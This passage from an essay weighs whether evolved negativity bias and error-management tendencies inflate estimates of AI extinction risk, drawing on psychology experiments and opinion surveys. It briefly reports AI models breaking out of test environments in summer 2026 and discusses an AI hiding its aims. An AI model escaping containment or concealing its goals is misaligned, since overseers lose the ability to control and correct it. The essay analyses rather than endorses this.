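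Sperlich and Unkelbach, psychologists at the University of Cologne, tested the role of rarity with evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike a neutral shape because they have seen it beside something pleasant or unpleasant. For example, they may begin to like a triangle shown with a kitten and dislike a square shown with a snake. If bad is generally stronger than good, the snake should have more effect than the kitten. In *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, Sperlich and Unkelbach report that they reanalysed data from a meta-analysis of such experiments and found no negativity bias.

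*Negativity Bias*, an article by Sperlich and Zorn (2026) in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a series of preregistered studies with 785 people. The researchers suspected that the earlier experiments had removed the bias by showing equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant pictures, so they varied the proportions. One group saw four shapes paired with positive pictures and one with a negative picture, and the negative picture had the stronger influence. For another group the proportions were reversed, and the positive picture had the stronger influence.

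The experiment produced a positivity bias by changing only the proportions. But it concerns mild likes and dislikes, and a picture of a snake is much less serious than a threat to someone's life. Sperlich and Zorn accept that evolution, as well as rarity, may give bad events extra weight.

If negativity bias is mainly explained by the rarity of bad events, the debunker's position is weaker, because extra attention to bad news would then be a sensible response to surprising information rather than a leftover from our evolutionary past. But while the rarity of an event is a good reason to notice it, it would be a mistake to conclude that such events are common.

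### One bias or many

The philosopher Jennifer Corns thinks psychologists should stop speaking of a general negativity bias. In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018), she argues that nobody has defined "bad", "good" and "stronger" clearly enough for any evidence to count for or against such a bias. Baumeister and colleagues treat it as a sign of strength both when people take longer to process bad information and when they process it faster, but neither result tests the hypothesis if both support it.

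It can also be hard to classify an event as good or bad. Corns gives the example of reading a colleague's detailed criticism of a draft, which is both unpleasant and useful. If the criticism has a lasting effect, whether that counts as the effect of a bad event or a good one depends on how the psychologist classifies it. Corns adds that expectation could explain many of the results. An insult from a romantic partner may affect a relationship more than a hug does because people expect hugs from a partner, not insults.

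In an interview with the British Psychological Society, *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, Baumeister said that negativity bias appears "pretty universal" when all else is equal, and that researchers who wanted to find a genuine exception had never found one. The conditioning experiments look like an exception, because bad was no stronger than good when the numbers of pleasant and unpleasant pictures were equal.

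Corns's criticism is convincing against negativity bias as a general principle but does little to undermine individual findings. Robertson and colleagues measured clicks, Fessler and colleagues measured ratings of truth, and both measures are clear. The criticism does mean that a debunker can't treat them as measures of a single tendency. Evidence that people click on gloomy headlines does not establish that they overestimate the chance of extinction, even if psychologists use the same name for both tendencies.

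There is good evidence of positive biases as well. Rozin and Royzman mention a book about them, *The Pollyanna Principle*. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (2023) notes that researchers have confirmed this in large and varied collections of text. It was true even of Upworthy's headlines, in which 2.83% of words were positive and 2.62% negative. People also cultivate happy memories by reminiscing and play down unhappy ones. Baumeister and colleagues suspect that this helps most people rate their marriages favourably although half of marriages end in divorce.

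The Belgian psychologist Guido Peeters and his colleagues plausibly reconcile the two tendencies. Good events are more common, so it makes sense to expect them by default, and bad events are more urgent, so it makes sense to watch for them. A person with both habits would be too relaxed about a danger they had seen no sign of, and would react sharply once they saw one. They could therefore underestimate or overestimate a danger, depending on what they had heard about it recently.

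### Evidence that the bias is an adaptation

The usual evolutionary explanation of negativity bias is the one behind error management theory. Baumeister and colleagues favour it but call their own argument "admittedly speculative". They point to people born unable to feel pain. Some bite off their fingers or tongues as children, and one didn't notice a ruptured appendix. These cases show how important it is to respond to harm, but not that people need to respond more strongly to harm than to benefits.

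An evolved bias should probably appear early in life, before a child has had much chance to learn it. According to *How COVID-19 News Affect Older Adults' Mental Health* (2023), studies have found that even young infants attend to and learn from negative information far more than positive information. But a well-cared-for baby sees many more smiles than angry faces, so an angry face could attract attention because it is unusual. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to show babies good and bad events that were equally unfamiliar.

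Other animals also learn quickly to avoid whatever has hurt them or made them ill, and they are slow to unlearn it, so the tendency probably didn't originate in human culture. Each animal may still learn from experience that harm is rare and important, but natural selection is the simpler explanation for why animals avoid dangers that are too serious to learn about by trial and error.

Evidence from different cultures also suggests that the bias evolved, but this evidence is weaker. Soroka and colleagues found a bias on average across six continents, and the characteristics of a country explained little of the variation. But people everywhere could have learned the bias, because bad events are probably rarer than good ones in most societies. The large differences between individuals don't rule out an adaptation, since people also differ in height and eyesight, but they make it harder to argue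 that everyone inherits an equally strong bias.

The most informative evidence would come from people whose lives are full of danger. If bad events carry more weight only because they are rare, they should carry less weight for these people, and good events should stand out more. Baumeister and colleagues raised this possibility in 2001, noting that most of the data came from Americans and Western Europeans, whose lives are unusually comfortable. A Cambridge University Press blog post about negativity in politics similarly suggests that people may show positivity biases when circumstances are bad enough.

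Fessler and colleagues instead predict that people will be more credulous about hazards where hazards are common, because disbelieving a true warning is riskier there. Both predictions could be correct, since one is about impact and the other about credulity. The small correlation in their second study fits their prediction, but they measured how dangerous people thought the world was, not how dangerous their lives had been. They also concede that readily believing warnings may lead people to see the world as dangerous, rather than the reverse.

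## Whether evolution distorts beliefs or only choices

An impala can correctly judge that a noise has only a 2% chance of being a lion and still run, because a lion's attack is so much worse than a wasted sprint. That difference in harm explains why natural selection would favor running, but it doesn't by itself explain why selection would favor false beliefs about lions. Anyone who wants to discount an estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe therefore has to show that fear has inflated it, because an evolved readiness to take precautions would not change the estimate.

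### Two jumpy impalas

Suppose failing to flee from a lion is nineteen times as bad for an impala as fleeing from a false alarm, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 5%. One impala judges the chance accurately and flees when it is above 5%. Another flees only when a lion seems more likely than not, but it overestimates the odds of a lion by a factor of nineteen. A noise with a 5% chance of being a lion has odds of 1 to 19, which this impala perceives as even odds. Both impalas therefore flee from the same noises, and nobody could tell by watching them which one has false beliefs.

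McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, complain that error management theorists tend to overlook the difference between behavioural and cognitive biases. A behavioural bias is a tendency to act in ways that risk one kind of mistake more than another, while a cognitive bias is a systematic gap between what someone believes and what the evidence supports. Their example is a film star in a singles bar who minds a missed romance so much more than a slap that he will approach any woman who has more than a 1% chance of welcoming him. If 2% of women would welcome him, and he knows it, he approaches all of them and gets slapped 98% of the time. He seems to overestimate his charms even though his beliefs about them are accurate.

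Haselton and Nettle defined adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, the film star believes that every woman in the bar wants him, but he plainly doesn't. Coughing is an even clearer case, because people often cough when there is nothing harmful to expel, and this needn't involve a false belief about the danger.

How cautious someone is depends on more than how probable they think the danger is. It also depends on how much worse they think one mistake would be than the other, and on whether they think they are in a situation where the two differ at all. McKay and Efferson show that an increase in any of these beliefs can produce the same caution, and that an upward bias in one can even hide a downward bias in another. For example, someone could underestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and still want strict precautions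 because they think extinction would be so terrible.

Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, make a similar distinction between cognitive biases and "outcome" biases. In their view, of the two, only a cognitive bias can be optimal. They add that evidence of a cognitive bias is hard to collect because only the affected individual experiences it.

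### Why selection might distort beliefs anyway

McKay and Efferson think an animal does best with accurate beliefs if it can have them. When something is rushing toward you, it is better to be ready too early than too late, but you can judge its arrival time correctly and still get ready early. Misjudging the arrival time has no further benefit. So selection should favour false beliefs only if something prevents accurate ones, for example if the necessary brain circuits would use too much energy. Error management theorists had left out the assumption that something prevents accurate beliefs.

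*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013), a review that Haselton co-wrote, gives several possible reasons why evolution would distort beliefs and not only choices. People seldom have good statistics on how often a danger occurs or how much harm each mistake does, and working it out is slow. A crude, exaggerated belief might take less brainpower and give a faster answer. A pedestrian who feels that a car is always coming gets much the same protection as one who has calculated the risk of not looking. An exaggerated belief might also be easier to evolve, because selection builds on what an animal already has and can't pass through a worse design to reach a better one.

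These reasons are persuasive for an animal with half a second to react, but much less so for a researcher who thinks about AI for years and then writes down a probability. Johnson and colleagues also stress that many scholars in separate fields arrived at the logic of error management independently, but much of that work concerns behaviour. Foster and Kokko's model of superstition assumes nothing about beliefs, largely because it is so hard to model what animals think, so their reasoning applies even to bacteria. If a bacterium can favour the less harmful error, doing so doesn't require a false belief.

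False beliefs could also evolve for reasons unrelated to avoiding danger. The University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident* describes a theory that overconfidence works like a peacock's tail. It leads to harmful mistakes that only able people can withstand, so it reveals who is able.

Fox (2024) takes a position between the two camps in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*. He accepts that people may inherit biases in perception and emotion. An approaching spider seems to move faster than an approaching ladybird, and a cliff seems higher from the top than from the bottom. But he thinks biases about things people can't perceive, such as whether a man is being honest, come from experience and culture. One of his examples is women's scepticism about men's commitment, which Haselton and Buss regard as evolved. Other researchers have found no such scepticism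 among women past menopause, or among women who very much want a committed relationship.

The result for older women doesn't really favour Fox, because an inherited bias might operate only while pregnancy is possible. The other result is harder to explain that way. If Fox is right, evolution has not biased people's beliefs about AI catastrophe, which nobody can see or hear in advance. Any bias they have would come from what they have read, heard and lived through.

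To show that beliefs themselves are distorted, researchers need a situation in which true and false beliefs lead people to act differently, which is hard to arrange. Wilke and Barrett had people search for fruit and other things in a computer game and predict after each attempt whether the next would succeed. Every correct prediction earned the same amount, so neither kind of mistake cost more than the other. People guessed as if they expected streaks, although the order was as random as coin tosses. But every way of guessing does equally well when the order is random, so someone who knew it was random could have guessed in streaks too. McKay and Efferson suggest repeating the experiment with successes and failures that alternate more often than they would by chance, so that anyone who expects streaks will lose money.

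McKay and Efferson find better evidence in a 1982 experiment by Abbey, who had men and women talk in pairs while other people secretly watched. Male observers saw more sexual interest in the women than female observers did. Both groups had watched the same conversations, so at least one seems to have had a biased belief, though the experiment couldn't show which. But McKay and Efferson point out that men and women may have come to the laboratory with different experience that justified different guesses.

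### Guessing red or blue

Ten years later, the same two researchers and the economist Ernst Fehr built a model that separates distorted beliefs from distorted choices, and ran a matching experiment (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020, *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*). In the model, the world is in one of two states, such as a stick or a snake in the grass, and people choose how to act one after another. Each person receives a private clue, revises their belief by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence), and usually picks the option with the better expected payoff. People also learn from the choices made before theirs.

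The model can include a cognitive bias that makes some harmless clues look like signs of danger. People don't know they have this bias, so they don't correct for it. Whether it misleads them depends on how strong it is and how reliable they think the clues are.

Let *q* be how often people think a clue is right, *p* their present belief that the danger is real, and *b* the extra share of harmless clues that the bias turns into warnings. They expect a warning with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If there is in fact no danger, warnings arrive with probability 1 − *q* + *b*. The belief is expected to rise whenever warnings are more common than people expect, which works out as

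*p* < *b* / (2*q* − 1).

Suppose people think the clues are right 60% of the time, so that 40% of clues in a safe world would be false warnings. If the bias raises that share to 60% or more, a safe world looks at least as threatening as a dangerous one should, and belief in danger will on average grow, whatever its starting level. If the bias raises the share only to 50%, the next clue will on average raise a belief below 50% and lower one above it. If people think the clues are right 90% of the time, a bias that doubles false warnings from 10% to 20% will on average raise only beliefs below 12.5%.

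So a mild bias is more likely to turn a tiny estimate into a small one than to make anyone nearly certain of disaster. This somewhat helps the debunker, because people who argue about AI often disagree over whether the chance of catastrophe is small or tiny. But the bias distorts estimates less when the evidence is good, so someone who uses it to explain away a 10% estimate has to say how poor the evidence behind that estimate was.

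In the model, when missing a danger does more harm than a false alarm, people need less confidence that the danger is real before they guard against it, but they form their beliefs in the same way. Efferson and colleagues simulated rows of 201 people and found that many could choose as if the danger were real while thinking it improbable. Beliefs moved consistently away from the truth only when the simulated people had a strong cognitive bias.

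The experiment, at the University of Zurich, had 670 participants. Someone rolled a die out of sight to decide whether the colour was red (one chance in three) or blue (two in three). The others each got a private clue that was right 60% of the time and guessed the colour. In half of the conditions, a right guess earned three Swiss francs and a wrong one lost three. In the other half, the stakes doubled to six francs when the colour was red, so wrongly guessing blue lost twice as much as wrongly guessing red.

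A person who has only a red clue to go on should put the chance of red at 43%, whatever the stakes. That person should guess blue when the stakes are equal but red when they are unequal, because the unequal stakes make red the better guess whenever its chance is above one third. Not all participants guessed this way, but red guesses rose from 16.9% with equal stakes to 58.8% with unequal stakes.

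Efferson and colleagues recorded people's guesses but not their beliefs, so some people may have come to think red was more likely once more money depended on it. But the results can be explained without a change in belief, because the participants knew the odds and the change in stakes was reason enough to guess differently.

Some participants read instructions that described the red state in terms of an agent, with "we will reward you" or "we will punish you" replacing statements that their income would rise or fall. This wording was meant to trigger an evolved tendency to suspect hidden agents, much like the one Clint thinks AI triggers, but it had no detectable effect on their guesses. However, a change of wording on a screen is a much weaker cue than a stranger's tracks in the dirt, and Efferson and colleagues accept that it may have failed to trigger a real bias.

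Participants who could see earlier guesses followed them to some extent. This didn't reliably change how often people guessed red on average, but when the stakes were unequal, it made guesses within a group more alike, and some groups settled largely on red and others on blue. In principle, a whole community can end up wrongly alarmed or wrongly calm without any bias in how its members think.

### Counting the safety margin twice

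If evolution has made people cautious only in their choices, that caution is no reason to change Hubinger's estimate. A critic could still object that he wants too much precaution for a 10% risk, but would have to compare the harm from too much precaution with the harm from too little. If evolution has also inflated people's beliefs about danger, the estimate itself needs correcting. Fessler and colleagues found a little direct evidence of this in people's modest tendency to believe claims about hazards.

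A person who overestimates a danger and also has a low threshold for acting on it applies the safety margin twice. Suppose the true chance of some danger is 1%, and a miss is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, so that responding is justified only when the chance is above 5%. If *F* is the loss from a false alarm, responding has an expected loss of 0.99*F* and doing nothing has an expected loss of only 0.19*F*. But if fear makes the chance feel like 10%, the expected loss seems to be 0.9*F* for responding and 1.9*F* for doing nothing. The person therefore takes a precaution whose true expected loss is about five times that of doing nothing.

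The 5% threshold already accounts for how bad a miss would be, so exaggerating the probability counts that harm twice. In this example, fear has multiplied the odds by eleven, and the effect depends on the true probability.

| True chance | Chance it feels like | Is responding worthwhile? | Does the person respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | No | No |
| 1% | 10% | No | Yes |
| 6% | 41% | Yes | Yes |

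Fear causes this person to make the wrong decision only when the true chance is between about 0.5% and 5%. If the true chance is 6%, they make the right decision even though their belief is badly wrong.

The same thing could happen when one person supplies the estimate and another sets the threshold. Price would have governments apply a very low threshold to the probabilities that experts quote. If an expert has rounded up to be safe, a government that applies Price's rule adds its own caution to the expert's. Experts could avoid this by giving their best estimate and leaving the safety margin to whoever makes the decision. Even then, the decision may include an extra margin because, as Johnson and colleagues mention, people tend to give very small probabilities too much weight.

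Beliefs and choices can also be biased in opposite directions. Dawson and de Meza's *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* starts from the puzzle that people are both overconfident, which spurs them to act, and averse to losses, which holds them back. If the two biases roughly cancel out, correcting only one would make decisions worse. Someone who is too optimistic about AI but very reluctant to gamble might be taking about the right precautions, and would take too few if they became less reluctant.

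### The fox that stops digging

People can also become too fearful without any inherited bias. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, illustrate this with a fox that finds a series of burrows. Some hold a rabbit, which the fox can eat, and others hold a badger, which may hurt it. In good country a quarter of the burrows have badgers, and in bad country three quarters do. The fox starts by thinking it is equally likely to be in good or bad country, and it can learn more only by digging.

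The fox gains one point for a rabbit and loses one for a badger, so digging gains points on average in good country but not in bad country. If the first burrow has a badger, the fox's belief that it is in bad country rises from 50% to 75%. It should still dig again, because it might discover that it lives in good country and benefit from that for the rest of its life. Once the badgers it has found outnumber the rabbits by two, its belief reaches 90%, and its best choice is to stop digging permanently.

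In good country, the chance that badgers will ever get two ahead of rabbits is (1/3)², or one in nine. After twenty burrows, about the same share of the foxes there, 11.1%, wrongly think that they are probably in bad country, and most of them gave up after a few unlucky digs. In bad country only 0.2% make the opposite mistake, because a fox that is too bold keeps digging and soon meets more badgers. Yet every fox is following the best possible rule. A more hopeful rule would keep some foxes in good country from giving up, but it would leave foxes worse off on average.

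Meacham and Bergstrom then let the fox listen at the burrow before it decides what to do. Badgers are now equally common everywhere, but they are much louder than rabbits in good country and only slightly louder in bad. A badger also does nineteen times as much harm as a rabbit does good. The foxes learn a little from the noises even when they walk away, so none stays wrong forever. Still, 8.8% of the foxes in good country wrongly think badgers are hard to hear, while 4.5% of those in bad country wrongly think they are easy to hear. Some of the frightened foxes have never met a badger and have judged only by the sounds.

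This could easily happen with everyday uses of AI. A hospital that tries a diagnostic program, sees two bad mistakes and bans it will never learn from its own experience that the program was usually right. A country that banned AI altogether might stay afraid of it for the same reason. But people, unlike these foxes, can learn from what others try. The hospital can read about results elsewhere, and companies have kept developing AI throughout the argument about its dangers, so avoidance can't have hidden the evidence from everyone.

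The model fits extinction badly because Meacham and Bergstrom assume that badgers hurt foxes but never kill them. Overly bold foxes are rare in the model only because foxes survive their mistakes and learn from them. If one badger in a thousand could kill every fox in the country, foxes might dig up hundreds of burrows without disaster and still learn little about that badger. Similarly, years of harmless chatbots are weak evidence about a much more capable system. People can learn safely only from dangers they survive, such as the models that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026.

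Meacham and Bergstrom also mention a fox whose ancestors evolved to tell good country from bad, but which lives after the badgers have died out. Because it never hears a loud badger, it may conclude that it lives where badgers are quiet. People who worry that a dangerous AI would hide its aims could make a similar mistake if they treat the absence of warning signs as evidence of concealment. The fox goes wrong because it never considers that there might be no badgers, whereas a person can consider that an AI might be harmless and ask what a harmless system would do that a deceptive one wouldn't.

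### Dangers that selection never met

Nervous impalas left more descendants than calm ones because lions caught fewer of them. An event that kills a whole species can't select for a better response, because it leaves no survivors to pass one on. Selection has therefore never tuned anyone's alarm to extinction. At most, people respond to AI with an alarm tuned to snakes, strangers and other dangers that their ancestors met repeatedly and that killed a few of them at a time.

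Johnson and colleagues defend evolved biases as generally useful, but accept that the likelihood and consequences of mistakes have probably changed a great deal since those biases evolved. Similarly, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that animals' rules of thumb can work well in nature but look foolish in an artificial setting.

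It is hard to say which way the mismatch runs for AI. Johnson and colleagues cite an analysis by Pacala and others which found that people are too slow to raise the alarm about environmental harm, given how much more inaction costs than action. Gassen and colleagues note that in Johnson and Fowler's model overconfidence should be strongest where uncertainty is greatest, and an untried technology is highly uncertain. On the other hand, an ancestor who ran from a harmless noise lost a few minutes, while a society that halts AI for no reason might lose years of medical progress.

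In Nesse's example, fleeing does 1% as much harm as an attack, so an animal should flee when the chance of a lion is above 1%. If people inherited that threshold and applied it to AI, it couldn't be right for both halting development and inspecting AI companies. Suppose a halt would do a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe it prevents. The right threshold would then be 10%, and people would be far too quick to call for a halt. If inspections would prevent the catastrophe and do only a millionth as much harm, the right threshold would be one in a million, and people would be far too slow to call for them.

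## Whether negativity bias produces worry about AI

An evolved negativity bias matters to this dispute only if it affects how people think about AI. The most direct test would be whether people with a stronger bias think an AI catastrophe is more likely. Without such a test, researchers can look for patterns that the bias should produce.

If negativity bias is the main source of worry about AI, alarming stories should increase that worry more than hopeful stories reduce it. Worry should fall as people learn about AI, because they can then rely less on gut reaction. It should also extend to everything AI might do wrong, since a tendency to overweight bad news isn't specific to extinction.

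### Dread and unfamiliarity

Negativity bias can't explain why people fear some dangers much more than others that kill as many. *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarises the psychologist Paul Slovic's research on this question since the 1970s. He and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards, including bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power, on characteristics such as how new they were and whether the people exposed to them could control them. Two scales, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the differences between hazards. Dread is high for hazards that are uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Dread mattered more. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

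Nuclear power scored high on both scales. In one comparison, students ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. The students were afraid of what an accident could do, though they didn't think nuclear power killed many people in an ordinary year.

A superintelligent AI would presumably score near the top on both scales, because it doesn't exist yet and people fear that nobody could control it. A chatbot that drafts emails would score low on dread, and it becomes more familiar every month. This may be why so many people fear the technology and use it anyway. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports the results of an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In the survey, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced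 for humans to control. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

Dread isn't obviously a mistake, because how much people should do to prevent a harm depends partly on whether it is fatal, widespread and beyond anyone's control. Dread distorts belief only if people treat how awful a disaster would be as evidence that it will happen.

### Five headlines and a lecture

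Alarming stories raise worry about AI slightly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with a total of 10,800 American and British participants. Each participant read either five headlines about AI's threats to humanity's existence, five about its present harms, such as misinformation, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

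The existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

This fits almost any account, including negativity bias. Even an impartial reader who sees five reports that AI might be dangerous has received some evidence, however weak, and should adjust slightly. To show negativity bias, researchers would need to find that five alarming headlines raise the same rating by more than five equally strong hopeful ones lower it. Hoes and Gilardi instead designed the experiments to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does.

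A live event seemed to have a larger effect. In March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares present the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered a moderator's questions and counterarguments for about 35, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people whose surveys before and after could be matched. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

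That rise overstates the change, because people chose from seven bands and the median moved up one band from the one centred on 50%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. How much people changed their answers depended on how much of the arguments they had already heard.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change |
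|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' estimates would change the most if warnings easily frighten people, but also if the arguments are good and only newcomers hadn't heard them. A second lecture could help separate these explanations. If Pinker spent an hour reassuring a similar audience and estimates fell by much less than six points, that would suggest people give warnings more weight than reassurance.

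The audience also wasn't typical. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. The speaker and the moderator were the study's two authors.

It is harder to say whether Coxon's resignation frightened the country. A week after his post, Public First polled 2,064 American adults for *Politico* about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with YouGov's 53% a year earlier. But someone could call a one in ten chance of disaster a moderate risk without calling the disaster likely, so the difference may come entirely from the wording.

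The Public First poll also shows that people don't believe every warning. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

### Do people who know more worry less?

If worry about AI came mainly from a gut reaction, people who understand the technology should worry less. The evidence mostly suggests that they worry more. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it were more likely to recognise its benefits. Knowing about a system and using it therefore seem to affect attitudes differently. The effect of use fits Wiggins's suspicion that everyday experience makes AI feel safe.

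At Harvard, people's familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with their estimates before the event, although everyone there had been interested enough to come. Many AI researchers, who know more about the technology than almost anyone, are worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

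None of this shows that knowledge causes worry. People may read more about AI because they are worried, and much of what they read will be warnings. Still, anyone who says that worry about AI comes from ignorance has to explain why it is so common among the well informed.

### Which harms people worry about

A general tendency to overweight bad news should make people worry about every kind of harm from AI, and to some extent they do. In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Eight in ten want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

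But people also distinguish between harms. In the last and largest of the Zurich experiments, participants rated both the immediate harms and the benefits of AI as more likely than existential harms over the next ten years. Both judgments are sensible, because misinformation and better software already exist. So any worry the bias adds doesn't stop people from judging which outcomes are more likely.

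Participants' ratings of impact are harder to defend. They thought existential risks would have about as large an impact as immediate harms if they happened. Someone who found extinction especially frightening would be unlikely to rate its impact the same as that of misinformation. The ratings seem to reflect insensitivity to scale, as in the experiment on drowning birds, more than an exaggerated fear of catastrophe.

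People also overlook some harms. Li and colleagues gave 960 American adults scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Most participants were aware of failures they could see in the output, such as invented facts, but many were unaware of failures in how developers had collected the data. Li and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people knew that image generators might take jobs but didn't realise that they themselves could get into legal trouble by using one. That fits Haselton and Nettle's view that people are gloomy about the world and confident about their own lives.

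Worry about AI also varies with politics. In the Public First poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump voters. Negativity bias doesn't obviously explain the gap. A simpler explanation is that Trump has played down the danger and his voters are more likely to trust him. Americans' views of AI are also mixed. According to the title and summary of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, they are optimistic about what AI will do for science, worry about jobs, and want to slow AI development but not stop it.

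### How a question can change the answer

More than half of Americans told YouGov it was at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, yet the median American in Coleman and colleagues' research put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%. YouGov's question had no deadline, which could explain part of the difference. But many people who call a catastrophe "somewhat likely" may mean only that it worries them.

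People's estimates of extinction risk also depend on how researchers ask for them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates as part of a tournament on threats to humanity, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw some examples of very low probabilities and gave their answers as odds. The median fell to one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

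Neither number is very reliable. People asked for a percentage may never consider anything between zero and 1%, and people who have just read examples of tiny probabilities tend to give a tiny one. The gap between the numbers suggests that most people have no settled belief about the chance of extinction for a bias to inflate. The gap is also far larger than any effect psychologists have attributed to negativity bias. In Fessler and colleagues' experiments, for example, people found statements about hazards only modestly more believable.

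Asking people about an unlikely event may itself raise their estimate of its probability. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post about the same tournament, explains that people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but overestimate it once someone asks them to think about it. If so, surveys will exaggerate the chance of any unlikely event, good or bad. Estimates of the chance that AI will end all disease by 2030 should be inflated in the same way, so this effect would not be a negativity bias.

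Experts are probably less suggestible. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, someone from the institute argued that most of the experts had already thought about the subject and that superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) are used to working with probabilities. A commenter accepted this but pointed out that if the change of format moved the superforecasters' answers by a factor of only a thousand, it would still transform the results.

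### What AI researchers say

The main evidence about specialists comes from a survey that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals. The survey included several versions of the question about extinction. In the version that the Harvard survey later adapted, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers.

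In the 2024 survey, more than half of 1,580 researchers put the chance at 10% or more. Alexander adds that 72% wanted the field to give safety research more priority, and that most participants were academics with no company affiliation. Researchers may have become more worried in a year, or the two surveys may have attracted different people. Only about 17% of the researchers invited to the 2022 survey answered it, and those concerned about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its future.

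Critics also object to how the question is framed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing favours talk of apocalypse over the harms that AI already does. A British survey instead let researchers describe their concerns in their own words. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the person who read and sorted thousands of the answers found the concerns far more immediate and more varied than talk of extinction would suggest.

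The findings of the two kinds of survey are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still, when asked what worries them, mention students who cheat or software that discriminates. But if extinction seldom comes to mind until a questionnaire raises it, most researchers aren't preoccupied with it. This weakens the idea that fear produced their estimates, though it also raises the question of how firmly they hold them.

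### Why experts disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for developing the kind of AI on which today's systems depend. Hinton and Bengio now campaign about its dangers, while LeCun says he isn't worried. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known figures' estimates of the chance of disaster, including 10 to 20% from Hinton, 20% from Bengio and less than 0.01% from LeCun. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent AI, says 99.9%. They don't all define disaster the same way, but that can't account for such a wide range.

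A bias that everyone has cannot explain why Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the risk from AI. Hinton's lower figure of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% is odds of 1 to 9,999, so Hinton's odds are over a thousand times higher. If negativity bias had trebled both men's odds, removing it would lower both figures but leave that ratio unchanged. To explain the gap, the bias would have to be vastly stronger in Hinton than in LeCun, and no experiment on negativity bias has found differences between people on anything like that scale.

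The same problem arises for groups. In the institute's tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The public's median was 2%. If the bias is universal, it affected the superforecasters too. They may be better at correcting for it, which would support the debunker's case, but they may also know less about AI.

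In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger of AI worked together to find out why. Their views had hardly converged after months of discussion, so ignorance of the other side's arguments can't have been the main reason they disagreed.

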